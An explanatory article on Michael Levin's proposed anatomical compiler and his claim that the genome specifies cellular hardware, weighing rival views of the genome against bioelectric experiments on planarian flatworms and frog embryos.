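# Michael Levin's anatomical compiler and his claim that the genome specifies cellular hardware

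## What an anatomical compiler would do

An anatomical compiler is a hypothetical tool that would turn a drawing of a body part or an organism into the signals that lead living cells to build it. Michael Levin, a biologist who directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, treats it as the end goal for regenerative medicine and bioengineering. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) describes a user drawing a plant, an animal, a replacement organ or a biobot (a small construct made of living cells). The drawing would show functional anatomy, such as the shape of a hand, without specifying genes or molecules. The compiler would return stimuli to apply to cells, along with a manual of further signals for controlling the finished structure's physiology and keeping it healthy. Levin expects similar signals to repair organs already in a patient's body.

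Nobody has such a tool, and Levin says biologists are "extremely far" from the control over form that it would require. The proposal also depends on his disputed claim that the genome specifies the parts of cells, while physiology that people can change determines the final anatomy. Levin has a financial interest in the work. He disclosed in *Biorobotics*, a talk to a robotics laboratory at ETH Zurich, that he co-founded Morphoceuticals, a company that hopes to trigger limb regeneration in mammals.

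### Compilers, printers and translators

In computing, a compiler translates a program from a language that people write into the machine code that a processor executes. A programmer can write one line that calls for the average of a list of numbers, and the compiler works out which memory locations to read, in which order to add their contents and where to put the result. Programmers once handled such details themselves, and in the 1940s some of them changed a program by moving cables. Levin often compares this to molecular biology, where he thinks researchers are still moving cables when they edit genes and redesign proteins. The Allen Discovery Center likewise complains that researchers work in biology's "machine code" by measuring and adjusting genes, proteins and cells, none of which refers to the shape of a hand.

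Synthetic biologists had already borrowed the word "compiler". *Towards a Behavioral-Matching Based Compilation of Synthetic Biology Functions* (2015) uses it for software that converts an abstract description of a biological function into something low-level, such as a DNA sequence. Levin's compiler would output stimuli instead, leaving the DNA unchanged.

The comparison with computing is loose in one important respect. A processor adds nothing to its machine code, so the compiler must supply every step. Levin expects the cells to supply most of the steps themselves, so he prefers to call the tool a translator or a communications device. A 3D printer for tissue would have to put each cell in its place. Someone editing genes would need to know which ones to change, and Levin (2020) argues in *How Groups of Cells Cooperate to Build Organs and Organisms* that this is very hard to infer for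 a complex anatomical result. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) describes the difficulty as an inverse problem: an engineer knows the outcome and has to find the low-level rules that would produce it. With a translator, someone would still have to find the stimuli that match the drawing, but they would be searching at a level where, if Levin is right, there are far fewer things to set.

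### How the idea developed

The idea of an anatomical compiler predates the name. In *Exploring Instructive Physiological Signaling with the Bioelectric Tissue Simulation Engine* (2016), Pietak and Levin introduced software that simulates voltages across a tissue, and announced further tools that would identify which manipulations should produce a desired anatomy. Levin presented the strategy on a slide in *What Bodies Think About*, his 2018 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS: target the stored pattern, rewrite it, and "let cells build to spec".

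Levin then used the verb "compile" in a 2020 interview with Grow, a publication of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. He imagined a computer-aided design system in which a user draws a creature and the drawing will "sort of compile down" into something real. The full phrase dates from 8 December 2020 at the latest, when the podcast Build The Future released the episode *Dr. Michael Levin of The Levin Lab*, whose full title includes "Anatomical Compilers".

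In the Grow interview, Levin describes a tool like design software and speaks of "total control of growth and form". By 2024 he was calling it a translator and had added the manual for looking after the result. In IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, an interview of November 2026, he describes his group as finding ways "to communicate anatomical goals to groups of cells", and asks what cells can build besides their species' normal body. He also says that the methods have not reached human patients. Much of this change is in vocabulary, because the 2018 slides already contrasted rewriting a goal with the "micromanagement of cell fates". Publicists have been less careful than Levin about how much work remains. Wyss Institute's *When Matter Makes Decisions*, a notice for a 2025 podcast, promises a compiler "that will revolutionize regenerative medicine".

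### Voltages, junctions and a limb that stops growing

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most of the genes relevant here contain instructions for making proteins, which do most of a cell's work. Some proteins switch other genes on or off, and biologists call the resulting set of interactions a gene regulatory network. Other proteins are ion channels, pores in the cell's outer membrane that let charged atoms such as potassium and sodium pass through.

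Channels interest Levin because they set a voltage. Cells pump potassium in and sodium out, so potassium tends to leak back out wherever a potassium channel is open. Each potassium ion carries out a positive charge, which leaves the inside of the cell negative relative to the outside, typically by tens of millivolts. This difference is the cell's resting potential. Opening sodium channels makes the inside more positive. Gap junctions also connect neighbouring cells, running directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Current flows through open gap junctions and evens out the neighbours' voltages, but a sharp boundary can persist where the junctions are closed. The arrangement of resting potentials across a whole tissue is its bioelectric pattern, and an experimenter can alter it with drugs that open or block particular channels, without changing the DNA.

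Some ion channels open or close in response to voltage, so a brief stimulus can switch a circuit of these channels into a new state that lasts after the stimulus ends. Nerve cells use this to store memories, and Levin proposes that other tissues use it to store information about shape.

Salamander limb regeneration illustrates how such information would be used. If a surgeon amputates an axolotl's leg anywhere along its length, cells at the wound multiply, form the missing parts, and stop when the limb is complete. A cut at the shoulder requires much more growth than a cut at the wrist, yet both end in the same limb, so a fixed amount of growth would be too much in one case or too little in the other. Levin concludes that the tissue works by feedback, in which some process detects the difference between the present anatomy and a target, and cells act to reduce that difference until little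 of it remains. Engineers call the target value of such a loop its setpoint, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. On Levin's account, the limb's setpoint is a rough specification of a shape, which he calls the target morphology.

Salamanders and newts can regrow limbs, but it is much less certain where a limb would store that specification. *Mechanisms of urodele limb regeneration*, a 2017 review of work on these animals, credits Levin and his colleagues with extensive evidence for a bioelectric code but still lists it among emerging ideas.

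### The spectrum of persuadability

If tissue works towards setpoints, an engineer can do more than assemble it piece by piece. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) arranges systems along an axis of "persuadability", according to the kind of tool that changes their behaviour most efficiently. He treats this axis as a continuum and picks out four regions of it.

Systems at one end respond only to rewiring. The controller has to understand every component and how the components interact, because the system doesn't correct its own errors. This approach is often good enough. Levin told Grow that anyone can repair a flashlight this way, and that it might also be possible to build a bladder, which is roughly a sphere, directly from stem cells on a scaffold. He does not expect direct construction to work for an arm.

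A system with a feedback loop needs less attention because the loop does the measuring and correcting. Its controller must still know where the setpoint is and how the system reads it.

If a system can learn, its controller doesn't need even that knowledge. People trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. Someone controlling the bird through its neurons would have to read the visual input, classify it, and drive the muscles that carry the bird to the right button. A trainer needs to know what the pigeon will work for and when to reward it, and the pigeon's brain makes whatever internal changes the task requires.

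Beings that use symbols and can revise their own goals, especially people, are at the far end. One reasons with them, which requires some understanding of what they believe and want. They do the rest, including deciding whether to go along with it.

Further along the axis, the controller needs to know less about molecular detail and more about the system's memories and what it can detect. Levin calls living tissue, seen this way, "agential material", meaning material whose parts pursue their own goals. Jamie Davies, an Edinburgh biologist and Levin's co-author on the subject, used "agent" in a more modest sense in a 2010 lecture. SynBioBeta's *A Different Biology* quotes him as saying that kidneys form through "individual agents following simple rules in a dumb way". Such agents might have no goals to rewrite, in which case an engineer who wanted them to build a different kidney would have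 to change the rules.

### Turning the dial

A heated room shows what control by setpoint gains and where it runs out. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and the air outside is at 5 °C. The first occupant has a heater wired by hand to deliver constant power. With power $P$, a loss of $k$ watts per degree and an outside temperature $T_o$, the room settles at

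$$T = T_o + P/k.$$

To get 21 °C, this occupant must know $k$ and $T_o$ and calculate from them that the heater should deliver 1,600 watts. That output is right only while $k$ and $T_o$ stay the same. The room settles at 11 °C if the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, or at 13 °C if somebody opens a window and doubles the heat loss.

The second occupant has a 3,000-watt heater and a thermostat, and sets the dial to 21. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater supplies the 2,600 watts the room needs on average, even though the occupant knows nothing about heat loss. Using the dial also avoids a conflict with the thermostat. If someone left the dial at 21 and tried to warm the room to 25 °C with a second heater, the thermostat would shut off the first. Levin thinks many drugs fail in a similar way,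 because they force a cell into a state that its own regulation then counteracts.

Controlling tissue cell by cell would mean deciding when each cell divides, where it moves and what type it becomes, and revising the plan each time a cell dies. The alternative would be to change the stored target and let the cells correct any difference from it. A thermostat comes with a labelled dial, but biologists have to discover whether tissue has an equivalent control and what each setting produces.

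The approach therefore depends on several conditions, the first of which is that a setpoint exists. Reliable regrowth does not prove this, because a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also rolls to the bottom, though the bowl contains no record of where the bottom is. Making the marble rest somewhere else requires reshaping the bowl, which is equivalent to rewiring the tissue. Control by goals requires something more like the thermostat's dial, a part that someone can change without altering the rest of the machinery. In *Biorobotics*, Levin calls it a strong prediction of his model that cells have access to a physical record of the large-scale target, and that researchers should be able to find, decode and rewrite it. His main evidence is a flatworm that continues to regenerate with two heads after a brief change to its voltage pattern.

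Finding a signal that starts growth is not enough to control what grows. Levin reports that one drug, monensin, induces a tail at a tail wound and a leg at a leg wound. The drug starts whatever the tissue at that site would build, so the experimenter does not have to specify a tail or a leg, but also cannot use the drug to specify a different structure. A compiler would need different signals for different drawings of the desired anatomy.

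Finally, the system has to be able to reach the new setpoint. With the air outside at 5 °C, an occupant who turns the dial to 40 gets 35, because the heater is already at full power. Levin is optimistic about the equivalent limit in cells and has said, "I think they can build almost anything." One of his reasons is the gall wasp, whose signals cause leaf cells to build a round, spiky structure in place of part of a flat leaf, with no change to the plant's genome. Galls show that what a tissue usually builds is a poor guide to what it can build. They are weak evidence of how wide that range is, and a user who could design any form would soon want some that no insect has induced.

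### Settling the question by experiment

Levin holds that only experiments can show where a system belongs on the spectrum, not definitions or knowledge of what it is made of. It belongs wherever the corresponding methods predict and control it most efficiently. By this rule, nobody should credit a thermos flask with knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because ordinary thermodynamics accounts for everything it does. The rule also excludes descriptions that are too simple, such as using Newton's laws alone to predict where a mouse at the top of a hill will go.

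His group ran a test of this kind on tadpoles, whose eyes, nostrils and jaws shift position as they become frogs. The team scrambled the tadpoles' faces and still got largely normal frogs. The organs took unusual routes, and some went too far and came back. Biologists had supposed that each organ travels a set distance in a set direction, which would have left these frogs with misplaced organs. The result rules out fixed movements and favours some form of error correction. It leaves open whether the tadpole holds a map of the whole face that someone could rewrite, or whether each organ responds to cues from its surroundings.

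A second test, further along the spectrum, involved gene regulatory networks, which researchers normally treat as pure mechanism, to be altered by rewiring. Levin and colleagues took mathematical models of these networks and applied the procedure that Pavlov used on dogs. They chose one node that produced a response when activated and another that did not, and repeatedly stimulated the two together. In some networks, the second node could then trigger the response alone, although the layout and strength of the connections had not changed. The memory lay in the network's state of activity. Nobody who thought of the networks as pure mechanism would have looked for this result. It is evidence about the models, and living cells may not behave the same way.

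Successful training shows that a tissue can be trained, but a failure may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong stimulus. A tissue's place on the spectrum also depends on the purpose. Levin remarks that an orthopaedic surgeon is right to see a patient as a machine and a psychotherapist is right not to. Evidence that a tissue responds to a new setpoint for one feature, such as the number of heads, therefore does not show how to control another.

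### The extension to AI

Levin envisions AI systems within the compiler that would translate human intentions into signals for cells. They would also interpret measurements of a tissue, so that a doctor could in effect ask it about its condition. He suggests combining language models with physiological measurement to do this. He proposed this in a 2024 article that presented no new data.

He also offers living tissue as a model for machines. At NeurIPS in 2018 he asked machine-learning researchers to help design "non-brittle" systems based on the way cells other than neurons process information. Engineers usually make robots reliable by building their parts to tight tolerances, but bodies have to work with parts that vary. Levin's favourite example is the kidney tubule of the newt, whose wall is normally about eight to ten cells around in cross-section. Newts with extra copies of their genome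 have larger cells and use fewer of them, and when the cells are enormous, a single one bends round on itself to form the tube. A robot with the same property could keep working after its components had changed size or failed. Levin acknowledges in his 2018 slides that engineers who want to copy this ability do not know which features of the biological network produce it.

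## Does the genome specify parts or outcomes?

An engineer can reset a tissue's target only if the genome does not fix that target, and Levin claims that it doesn't. New Atlas' *New intelligence model could upend biology, genetics, medicine and AI* quotes an April 2024 interview in which he said that the genome encodes each cell's microscopic hardware, meaning its proteins, and that everything after that is software. He called the result "amazing hardware that does some stuff by default, out of the box", and said it is highly reprogrammable.

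On this account, DNA specifies proteins, whose default behaviour in a fertilised frog egg is to build a frog. The final anatomy depends on activity that runs on those proteins, such as a pattern of voltages, and an experimenter can change that activity without changing the DNA. Levin (2023) points out in *Darwin's agential materials* that DNA doesn't specify all of the hardware either, because cells also inherit their internal skeleton and membranes directly from earlier cells.

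This claim has a weak reading and a much stronger one. The weak reading is that the genome contains no picture of the body, which few biologists would dispute. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain that "blueprint" is a poor name for the genome because stretches of DNA do not correspond to parts of an animal the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. The genome is also too small to list the number, position and type of every cell.

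The strong reading is that the same genome supports many anatomies and that physiology determines which one develops. Levin holds this view too. In 2024 he listed four dominant ideas that he thinks have constrained medicine, the first being that the genome determines final outcomes. An anatomical compiler that left DNA unchanged could work only if the strong reading is true, but several of his best-known arguments support only the weak one.

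### Predicting a body from its DNA

Baby axolotls have forelegs and young tadpoles do not. Biologists have sequenced the genomes of both frogs and axolotls, but nobody can predict from the sequences whether a "frogolotl", an animal made from a mixture of frog and axolotl cells, would have legs. They also can't predict whether the legs would contain cells of both species or grow back after an amputation. Levin adds that biologists cannot predict even an ordinary animal's anatomy from its genome alone, and have to compare the genome with that of a species whose anatomy they already know.

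Levin is right about the state of the art, but a failure to predict anatomy from the genome could mean either that the information is absent or that nobody can yet decode it. Protein folding is a reason not to assume that it is absent. In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme could fold itself back into its working shape, which meant that its sequence determined the shape under suitable conditions. No program could predict such shapes with high accuracy for many proteins until AlphaFold 2 in 2020, and it relied heavily on comparisons with related sequences.

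One of Levin's own examples, Conway's Game of Life, supports the same conclusion. In the game, a few rules determine whether each square on a grid is on or off at the next step, depending on its neighbours. Some starting patterns produce "gliders", shapes that travel across the grid. None of the rules is about gliders, but together with the starting pattern they fully determine what the gliders do. A programmer who wanted a glider to travel at a different angle would have no obvious way to work out which rule to change.

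Levin thinks biology has the same asymmetry. He grants that one can watch, or potentially simulate, how an anatomy emerges from a given genome. But he calls the inverse problem, working back from an arbitrary anatomy to protein sequences, unsolvable in general. This is a serious obstacle to designing bodies by editing DNA. It would be just as serious if the genome determined every detail of the body, so it cannot show that the genome leaves the outcome open.

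The frogolotl does show something more, because some of its cells carry a frog genome and others an axolotl genome, and they begin in an arrangement that neither species' egg produces. Whether it grew legs might depend on how many cells came from each species and where they were, so neither genome alone would be enough to predict it. But a biologist who thinks genomes direct development could accept this, since each genome evolved to work among cells of its own species.

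A direct test of the strong reading would change the physiology without changing the DNA, then look for a different anatomy that lasts. Levin's two-headed flatworms are the leading candidate. A separate question is how many forms a single genome allows. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, a study of gene activity in moving constructs made of frog cells, lists this among the field's gaps in knowledge.

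### Untidy genomes and oversized cells

Levin also bases an argument on planarian flatworms. Many planarians reproduce by tearing themselves in two and regrowing the missing halves, so mutations that arise in body cells can pass to later generations. Levin says that 400 million years of this have left planarians with chaotic genomes. Their cells even differ in how many copies of the chromosomes they have. Yet planarians regenerate very well, resist cancer and apparently do not age. Levin argues that if the genome drives function, the animal with the messiest genome should be the least likely to function so reliably.

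That conclusion holds only if the disorder extends to the sequences that matter for regeneration. A worm that cannot rebuild itself leaves no descendants, so natural selection should remove the most damaging mutations and let harmless ones accumulate. Mitchell and Cheney also expect genomes to tolerate a good deal of alteration, because many genes contribute to each feature and development already has to cope with molecular noise. A disordered genome that still works is evidence of robustness, but that robustness could come from the way genes interact, from a stored physiological target or from both.

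The newt's kidney tubule is better evidence, because it stays the same size even when extra copies of the genome make its cells enormous. *Mind Everywhere*, an article on goal-directedness in biology, emphasises that the cells use different molecular mechanisms to reach the same result. If the genome specified "eight cells in a ring", the enormous cells would have formed an enormous tubule. The genome therefore cannot contain that kind of instruction, and something in the tissue seems to respond to the tubule's size.

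These results do not show where the preferred size comes from. The extra copies contain the same genes as the originals, so the genome could still specify the size indirectly, through proteins that respond to curvature or tension. A thermostat permanently set to 21 °C at the factory would also correct for an open window. Levin's strong reading requires a preferred size that can be adjusted, and error correction alone is not evidence of that.

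*Mind Everywhere* also describes planarians in water containing barium, which blocks the potassium exchange their cells need. The worms' heads degenerate, and then the worms grow new heads that tolerate barium. Their cells adapt by raising the activity of a handful of genes. Here the genome seems to be a stock of possible responses, but it is not known how cells so quickly find the useful ones for a problem their ancestors presumably never faced.

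### Rival accounts of the genome

Some biologists reverse the computer comparison, treating the genome as software and the organism as hardware. Kamoun (2017) does this in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*. He imagines aliens who take a phone apart and understand every circuit, but still cannot explain why its keyboard begins with QWERTY. They make progress by comparing phones, finding some with a different layout and tracing both layouts back to old typewriters. He argues that biologists who compare related organisms can likewise make educated guesses about which DNA to edit, without understanding the whole organism.

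Levin and Kamoun both want to avoid having to master every component, but they disagree about where to intervene. Levin takes biologists' reliance on comparing species as evidence of how little they can read from a genome, while Kamoun considers comparison a practical way to work. It should work best when a relative already has the desired trait, and someone who drew an animal unlike any existing one would have much less to compare.

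Bard (2013), in *Systems Biology*, describes the genome as a database that cells consult as needed, rather than a program. One of his examples is the developing heart, where a single outflow tube divides into two. Two streams of blood spiral through the tube, and their pressure distorts its inner wall and starts a partition between them, which cells then strengthen and complete. The partition therefore depends on the heart's existing shape and blood flow as well as on genes. This supports Levin's view that DNA does not contain the plan of the organ, but Bard also holds that no level of biology has preferred status. If he is right, there is no special reason to think that anatomy is stored in the bioelectric layer.

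The strongest case for genomic control comes from Eric Davidson's work on sea urchins. DNA contains regulatory sequences as well as sequences that encode proteins. Proteins bind to the regulatory sequences and switch nearby genes on or off. Davidson's group disturbed these genes to work out which ones controlled which others in the early embryo. He and Isabelle Peter then built a model in which each gene is either on or off, depending on a logical combination of its inputs. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* (Deichmann, 2023) reports few inconsistencies between the model's predictions and the gene activity measured in embryos.

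Davidson concluded that the genome entirely regulates early development, at least in sea urchins. He thought nothing else could ensure that embryos of the same species turn out so much alike. He also proposed that body plans evolve through changes to the network's regulatory DNA. Deichmann cautions that a pattern that looks self-organised may have a detailed genetic specification. Fruit fly embryos, for example, form evenly spaced stripes of gene activity. Theorists had an elegant explanation in which chemicals react and spread until stripes appear by themselves, but the biologist Michael Akam argued in 1989 that separate genetic instructions more likely positioned each stripe.

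Davidson's model successfully predicts which genes are active in which cells, though building it took years of experiments as well as sequences. It does not yet predict shape, and Deichmann lists the role of cell and tissue mechanics among the open questions. Davidson's argument from reliability concerns normal development, where Levin also expects cells to follow their default.

Mitchell and Cheney propose instead that the genome contains a compressed generative model of the organism. They borrow the idea from autoencoders, neural networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and rebuild something similar from the compressed version. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses can generate a new horse, although no single number in the narrow layer represents a leg. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the DNA sequence is the compressed version, and the developing embryo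 decompresses it.

The DNA sequence affects how strongly molecules bind to one another, and those affinities help determine which genes are active in which cells. Much of the rest follows from physics. Mitchell and Cheney illustrate this with a picture by the embryologist Conrad Waddington, in which a ball rolls through valleys in a sheet of canvas while genes pull on the canvas from below with ropes. The genes shape the valleys, which correspond to the bowl in the previous section's marble example, but they don't push the ball.

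Mitchell and Cheney's account allows one genome to produce several bodies. Temperature determines the sex of some reptiles, and an ant colony can contain workers, soldiers and queens that differ greatly in form. Mitchell and Cheney say that the genome encodes all of these possibilities and that the environment helps determine which one develops. They also expect unusual conditions to reveal stable forms that natural selection never favoured. A lasting two-headed worm would be such a form, so it would not refute them. Their account still differs from Levin's on whether tissue merely settles into one of several stable forms or also stores a target that an experimenter can rewrite.

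Levin has moved closer to this account, or perhaps was always close to it. His 2023 article compared the genome to the compressed layer of an autoencoder, and Mitchell and Cheney note that he and his colleagues had independently made similar observations. In June 2025, *Trends in Genetics* published Mitchell and Cheney's article alongside *What does evolution make?*, by Benedikt Hartl and Levin, which also describes the genome as a generative model. Hartl and Levin extend Mitchell and Cheney's view more than they rebut it, adding that physiological computation between genes and anatomy gives development a degree of plasticity and robustness that a merely complicated, indirect mapping would not.

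By September 2026, Levin and his collaborators were writing that the genome "instantiates a generative model of the organism" (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026, *On Growth and Form, and Function*). They control the growth of simulated tissue by adjusting a network that represents gene regulation. In Levin's terms, this changes the hardware, so even his own collaborators have looked to the hardware for ways to control the whole shape.

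### Genetic switches and the argument from distance

Inherited differences between species largely follow differences in their DNA. Levin can reply that different hardware has different default behaviour. Regulatory DNA makes this reply harder to defend, because many differences in anatomy come from changes in when and where cells make a protein, not in the protein itself. For example, some freshwater sticklebacks have lost the pelvic spines of their marine relatives because they lack a regulatory sequence near a gene called *Pitx1*, which still encodes the same protein. When researchers gave such fish a working copy of *Pitx1* controlled by the missing sequence, the fish developed pelvic structures again.

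Mitchell and Cheney consider regulatory sequences at least as important as those that encode proteins. If the genome contains only a parts list, as Levin's shortest statements suggest, the stickleback is hard to explain. Levin could count the regulatory connections as hardware too, like a computer's wiring. That position is defensible, but it means the genome specifies an outcome, the species' normal anatomy under ordinary conditions, as well as the parts and much of their wiring.

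A gene can also act as a high-level command. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Basel activated *eyeless*, the fruit fly's version of the gene *Pax6*, in tissues that normally become wings, legs and antennae, and the flies grew extra eyes there. The mouse version of the gene also produced extra eyes, and they were fly eyes. *Pax6* evidently does not contain a description of an eye, since the mouse gene would then have specified a mouse eye. It starts a process whose details the fly's cells supply, much as Levin hopes a physiological signal will. His group has induced eyes in tadpoles by changing voltages, but *Pax6* shows that a gene can also be a simple trigger for a complex organ.

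Levin's case for physiology ultimately depends on how directly the changes an engineer can make relate to the anatomy the engineer wants. He notes that cells have mechanisms for altering DNA in response to events in the body, but they could not use them to produce a longer neck, for example, unless something worked out which changes to make. He expects signals that alter a tissue's setpoint to relate much more directly to the result.

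This is a better argument than the failed predictions, because it doesn't depend on whether the information is in the genome. A program's machine code determines everything the program does, but most people would still rather use the menu. But genes aren't always farther from anatomy than physiological controls are. *Pax6* is a short route to an eye, while the voltage of one cell may be very far from the shape of a hand. An engineer would have to measure the distance from each control to each structure.

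There may also be simple ways to alter traits that involve thousands of genes by changing the genome. Breeders can select for one trait without altering the average of every other trait, even though each genetic variant affects several. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to image generators in which a user can change a face's age or hair independently by adjusting a combination of many internal numbers. Selection finds a workable combination over generations, so breeders don't have to calculate a solution to Levin's inverse problem. Selection can't restore a hand that someone has lost. A drug that altered the target in the remaining tissue could help, if such a target exists, and so could a treatment that briefly switched on the right gene.

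### A source of form outside physics

Levin has since proposed a much more contentious explanation of where form comes from. *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2026) argues that biologists need to study a structured, non-physical space of patterns. He calls it "Platonic space", after Plato's theory that ideal forms exist independently of physical things. In *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (Levin, 2025), he says it contains the properties of mathematical objects and perhaps other patterns that people observe as anatomy, physiology and behaviour.

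The argument starts with mathematics, and Levin (2026) insists in *A short argument on Platonic Space* that it does not rest on xenobots. Physicists could not discover some facts, such as the distribution of prime numbers, with their instruments, and different physical constants would not have changed these facts. He holds that people discover these facts rather than invent them, and that evolution uses them without having to create them. For example, once an animal has evolved an ion channel that responds to voltage, it has the equivalent of a transistor.

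*Ingressing Minds* extends this from mathematical truths to minds, which Levin treats as more active patterns in the same space. He proposes that minds relate to bodies as mathematical facts relate to physics, and that both organisms and machines draw on these patterns. In *Platonic space*, Levin (2025) describes a body as a "pointer" to such patterns. He hopes to explore the patterns with constructs made of living cells, because the constructs have an ordinary genome but no history of selection for their new forms. He thinks these constructs could reveal a cause of form besides heredity and environment.

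Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Levin said that none of his many unpopular positions had generated more pushback than this one. He also apologised to collaborators and colleagues "for any shrapnel".

Someone can accept Levin's starting point about mathematics and still reject the rest of his argument. Mathematical truths hold for every embryo, so they cannot alone explain why an axolotl grows forelegs at a stage when a tadpole has none. Levin would answer that the two bodies point to different patterns. But the difference in legs would then still depend on a difference between the bodies, which a biologist would look for in their genes, cells and surroundings. The further claim that some patterns are minds needs separate evidence.

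The hardware claim does not depend on Levin's ideas about Platonic space. A biologist who thinks no such space exists can still ask whether a brief change in voltage permanently alters what a worm regrows. Levin says he has doubted for more than 40 years that physical facts are the only facts, but began to discuss this publicly only in 2025. His 2023 article set out the hardware claim and stated that the research did not support non-naturalistic explanations for evolution. In 2024 he called his position "pragmatic and naturalist".

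## Experiments in which a signal changed what cells built

### Flatworms that keep growing two heads

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues reported the most direct test so far of the strong reading in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017). They cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica*, a planarian flatworm about a centimetre long, and put the middle pieces in octanol, a chemical that closes gap junctions. After three days they moved the pieces to plain water, where octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of almost 600 pieces had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest were eyeless with no clear front or back. Pieces of this size kept only in plain water never grow two heads.

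The team then cut the worms again without octanol. All 100 two-headed worms regrew two heads, and this continued through months of further cuts, although nobody had edited their DNA. But the middle of a two-headed worm lies between two heads, so its cut ends are probably much alike, and any process that tells front from back by comparing them would detect little difference. The worm's abnormal anatomy might therefore be enough to make it regrow two heads each time.

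That explanation doesn't work for the worms that looked normal. They had one head and one tail, yet 23% of 155 grew two heads when the team cut them again, up to eight weeks after the original treatment. In their tails, Durant and colleagues found that the tail gene they measured was as active as in untreated worms and the stem cells were dividing in the usual places. They found no activity in the head genes they checked. The voltage did differ, because a normal worm's tail cells are more negative inside than its head cells, but in the worms that went on to grow two heads, the tail had a voltage like a head's.

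To test whether the voltage mattered, the team used SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes planarian cells more negative. Of 102 two-headed worms cut and treated, 34% regrew as one-headed worms and stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All untreated controls kept two heads. The drug also worked on the normal-looking worms, only 1% of which then grew a second head.

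A brief drug treatment had therefore changed what a worm with an unedited genome would build weeks later, as the strong reading predicts. It is less clear that the treatment had set a new target. In Durant and colleagues' own model, octanol breaks down a memory that normally guarantees a tail at the rear. Head and tail formation then compete at the wound, and a head forms about a quarter of the time. On that account, the treatment erased an instruction and left the result to chance. The odds depend on where the worm is cut. In an earlier experiment, all the pieces taken from just in front of the tail had grown two heads.

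The evidence that voltage stores the change is also incomplete. Gap junctions carry small molecules as well as current, so octanol disturbs both. The voltage dye could reveal only the outermost layers of cells. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review, lists other ways to produce two-headed worms, including drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine. Biologists can also produce them by silencing β-catenin, part of the Wnt pathway, a chemical signalling system that helps determine where a planarian's head and tail form. Durant and colleagues accept that other mechanisms probably contribute, but argue that existing models of the Wnt pathway cannot explain why the change survives repeated cutting.

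When a worm grew two heads after a trip into space, critics questioned how unusual such worms are. Levin's group replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration that cannot be explained by a null hypothesis* (2017) that it had observed many thousands of *D. japonica* over 17 years, and that most of the critics' examples came from other species. This dispute matters less for the octanol experiment, which had its own controls.

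### Heads that resemble those of other species

Octanol had a different effect on another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015) treated more than 243 tail-end pieces for three days and examined them a week later. Some had grown the species' usual pointed head. Others had round heads like *Schmidtea mediterranea*, triangular ones like *D. japonica* or, less often, the thick neck and cat-like ears of *Polycelis felina*. Brain shape changed too. Heads resembling those of closer relatives were more common, although those lineages separated from *G. dorotocephala* at least 100 million years ago.

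The team measured the resemblance by marking the same points on each head and calculating how far apart the average shapes were, ignoring size and orientation. The *P. felina*-like heads were a good match, at 0.09 from real *P. felina* and 0.38 from *G. dorotocephala* heads regrown in plain water for the same ten days. The other two matches were much less convincing. The triangular heads were 0.14 from both real *D. japonica* and the heads regrown in water, while the round ones were 0.22 from *S. mediterranea* and 0.21 from the heads regrown in water. Emmons-Bell and colleagues emphasise a comparison with intact adult *G. dorotocephala*, which makes the resemblance to other species look stronger.

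All of these heads returned to the normal *G. dorotocephala* shape within about 30 days, so some record of that shape, whether in the genome or elsewhere, evidently survived the octanol. The experiment shows that one genome can temporarily support several head shapes, but the experimenters could not choose which one a worm would grow.

### Eyes on a tadpole's gut

The best-known attempt to induce a particular organ used embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis* (2012), Pai, Aw and colleagues reported that two patches of cells in the future head become about 10 millivolts more negative than their neighbours before the eyes form. When the team made those patches less negative, nearly half of the tadpoles had malformed or missing eyes. Doing the same to cells elsewhere in the embryo had no significant effect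 on the eyes.

The team then tried to produce eyes in new places. They injected four-cell embryos with messenger RNA, a short-lived copy of a gene that cells use to make a protein. This RNA encoded a defective part of a potassium channel, which disabled the cells' own channels and so changed their voltage. About 20% of the tadpoles grew stray eye tissue, such as a lens or a patch of pigment, and 7.5% grew complete extra eyes with a lens and retina. Most of the extra tissue was in the head, but some was on the gut or in the tail. About a quarter of the tadpoles had defects in their normal eyes.

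An injection that makes a cell produce a new protein changes what Levin calls its hardware, but Pai and colleagues could still separate the effect of the voltage from that of the protein. They gave other embryos a sodium channel and raised them in four concentrations of sodium, which changed the voltage while the added protein stayed the same. Extra eyes appeared at only one concentration. In another test, they injected the defective potassium channel together with an unrelated channel that counteracts its effect on voltage, and the proportion of tadpoles with extra eye tissue fell from 20% to 2%. These results show that voltage matters, but the experimenters controlled it by adding channels, and a compiler that only sent signals would have to use the channels that cells already have.

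Much of the pathway from voltage to eye is familiar biochemistry. The change in voltage lets calcium into the cells, and a drug that blocks the calcium channels reduced the proportion of tadpoles with extra eye tissue from 24% to 5%. Blocking gap junctions made no such difference, which suggests that these eyes do not depend on communication across the whole tissue. The altered cells switch on *Pax6*, the gene that can start an eye in a fly. *Pax6* also affects voltage, since disabling it removed the normal voltage patches in most embryos. The voltage change can start a frog's eye outside the tissue that forms the nervous system, which *Pax6* alone cannot do.

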